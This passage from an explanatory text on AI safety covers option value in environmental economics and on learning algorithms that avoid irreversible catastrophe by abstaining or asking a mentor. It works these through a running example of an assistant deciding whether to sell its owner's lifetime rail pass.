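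The agent can learn if most situations are close to familiar ones. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains outside a trusted region, which it divides into small cells. Within a cell, it follows the policy until it has enough data to conclude that this is harmful, then abstains there permanently. The number of trials needed grows only logarithmically as the permitted failure probability shrinks, so planning for a million rounds instead of a thousand lowers that probability by a factor of 1,000 but only roughly doubles the trials. But each trial can do harm, so the method works only where the agent can tolerate several bad outcomes. Permanently giving up the policy in one cell is a smaller risk, because it loses at most 1 per round.

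A wrong human model is a more serious problem, because lowering δ doesn't reduce the risk it creates. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that makes the evidence favour a false rival, as when the owner misread time zones. The true objective can then be ruled out with a probability of about 1%, however small δ is. For the pass, that is the whole permitted risk. If L/g is 100,000, the chance of such an error has to be below 0.001%, which would be hard to show for any model of human behaviour. Before an action that could cause a very large loss, evidence that tests the human model is more useful than further answers interpreted through it.

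Waiting can also be harmful. If delay loses W when the candidate is false, acting improves the outcome by g + W in that case, so the limit on δ becomes (g + W)/L. When W is as large as L, the limit is at least 1, and there is no reason to demand strong evidence before acting. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives global warming as an example. Waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending, but irreversible warming may continue in the meantime.

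### The value of keeping options open

Economists have studied the reason for waiting since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year showed that an irreversible project can be worth postponing even if its expected benefits exceed its costs. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, explain the argument with a planner who can develop a piece of wild land now or later. Let A be the future value of leaving the land wild and B the future value of developing it. If the planner will learn A and B before deciding, waiting gains

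expected value of max(A, B) − max(expected value of A, expected value of B).

This difference, called the option value or quasi-option value, is never negative, because the planner can always ignore what they have learned.

Suppose there is a 0.3% chance that the owner of the pass wants a night's sleep. The collector will pay 100 euros today or 90 next month, and by then the assistant will know what the owner wants. The average results are:

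| Plan | Average value in euros |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the pass permanently | 30 |
| Sell today | 100 |
| Sell next month, whatever the assistant learns | 90 |
| Wait, then keep or sell | 120 |

The option value is 120 − 90 = 30 euros, and waiting is 20 euros better than selling today. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, warns against comparing the option value alone with the gain from acting now instead of never. Here that gain is 100 − 30 = 70 euros, so comparing it with 30 would wrongly favour selling today. The comparison must also include the value of being able to sell later without learning anything, which is 90 − 30 = 60 euros. The two values total 90 euros, which exceeds 70.

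Investment theory has its own option value, which measures how much the ability to postpone improves the best plan. In this example it is 20 euros. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two concepts are equivalent, but Traeger shows that they differ in general.

An assistant that values questions one at a time can underestimate the option value. One answer in favour of "sleep" raises its probability from 0.3% to 0.7%. The pass is then worth 70 euros on average, so the assistant would still sell it for 100 euros, and asking a single question seems worthless. A second such answer raises the probability to 1.6%, and the assistant should then keep the pass. If the collector's offer stays at 100 euros, the two questions together are worth about 5.60 euros.

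Fisher and Hanemann's main example, which is partly hypothetical, concerns a wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Mexico. Developing its habitat would have destroyed the chance to breed a perennial corn. The expected future benefits were $3.11 billion from development and $0.76 billion from preservation. The option value was $0.33 billion, so development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. Option value is not always so important. The OECD chapter cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forest benefits other countries.

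The argument assumes that the planner can learn without developing the land. If the planner can learn only by taking the irreversible action, waiting has no such advantage. The OECD chapter adds that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved. In that case, selling the pass has the higher average value, 100 against 30, but choosing by the worst case would still mean keeping it. Option value therefore justifies waiting only while there is something to learn.

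Economists also disagree about how far the result extends beyond all-or-nothing decisions. Earlier papers identified conditions under which a decision-maker who expects to learn more should commit more now, not less. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that sufficient conditions were mistaken for necessary ones in some of these papers, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

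### Asking a mentor instead of testing

A system can avoid some irreversible mistakes by asking someone who already knows what to do, as the pessimistic agent does. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses how often it has to ask. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that probability. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of getting through all the rounds, and its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

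Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's actions are nearly as safe in similar situations, so that copying an action from a situation at distance d lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most K · d, for a constant K. Even so, they prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks the mentor for help tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1. In the worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

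The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and sets which action is safe in each one independently. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 times (these numbers are not from the paper). The agent then asks nothing in at least 90% of the sections, so it has to guess there, and it makes about 450,000 mistakes. If K is 1, each mistake has an average probability of 1/40,000 of causing a catastrophe, but the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe in all the rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

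The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. A finite Littlestone dimension is sufficient. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner that sees the right answer after every round. A finite VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which the class allows every combination of two actions, is also sufficient if the situations are not too concentrated in a few places.

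Plaut and colleagues' algorithm gives a weight to each policy in a finite approximation of the class. At random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of policies that disagree, but never deletes any. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights. It takes that policy's action only if the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks the mentor if not. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. As the number of rounds T grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks tend to zero.

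### Irreversible environments and the cost of asking

An agent that has to achieve something must do more than avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents whose actions determine which situations they face next, with no resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Low reward in "Hell" therefore counts against the agent even if it did as well as possible there.

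The proof converts one learning problem into another in three steps:

- A learner that normally sees the right answer every round can learn from a random sample of rounds instead.
- This learner can avoid catastrophe if it also asks in unfamiliar situations.
- If its regret for catastrophe is at most R under every measure of catastrophe that satisfies the similarity assumption, its total reward is at most (T + 1) · R below the mentor's.

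The third step works because an agent that is unlikely to take irreversible actions the mentor wouldn't take tends to end up in situations similar to the mentor's.

Both the reward regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. This is slower than T, but only slightly slower when n is large. The table uses the leading powers alone, without constants or logarithms, to show the share of a million rounds in which each algorithm asks:

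| Features | Original algorithm | Algorithm for irreversible environments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

With ten features, halving the share in the last column takes about four million times as many rounds. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires full observation of the situation, a perfect measure of similarity and a lot of computation. They suggest starting with a set of recorded examples, which could greatly reduce the number of questions.

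### How far a mentor can replace the surviving set

An agent of this kind doesn't need a list of candidate objectives. Because it never uses rewards, the same behaviour satisfies the guarantee for every objective that meets the similarity assumption. The agent can therefore protect the owner's sleep without knowing that the owner values sleep, as long as the mentor protects it.

But the mentor's policy must be in the agent's policy class, just as the true objective must be on an elimination test's list. Like the cautious imitator, the agent copies the mentor's errors. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that it does nearly as well as the mentor. They note that an earlier method by Vanessa Kosoy can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. However, that method assumes finitely many situations and hypotheses.

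The similarity check can fail when an action is irreversible. Suppose the mentor has often sold unused rail tickets. If the assistant treats the lifetime pass as another rail ticket, it will sell the pass without asking. An assistant that still has "sleep" in its surviving set would notice the possible loss of 9,900 euros. If the designers forgot to list "sleep", a mentor might still prevent the sale. But a mentor may not be available. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every AI system can have a human supervisor as the number of systems grows.

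The assistant could combine the two methods by selling the pass itself only if the e-value against every candidate under which the sale would be a loss has reached that candidate's L/g, and asking the mentor otherwise. If the mentor wrongly approves such a sale with probability m, the total probability of wrongly selling the pass is at most δ + m, so m has to meet the same standard as δ. If the mentor wrongly approves 2% of such sales, an owner who wants a night's sleep would lose up to 198 euros on average, while the sale could gain only 100.
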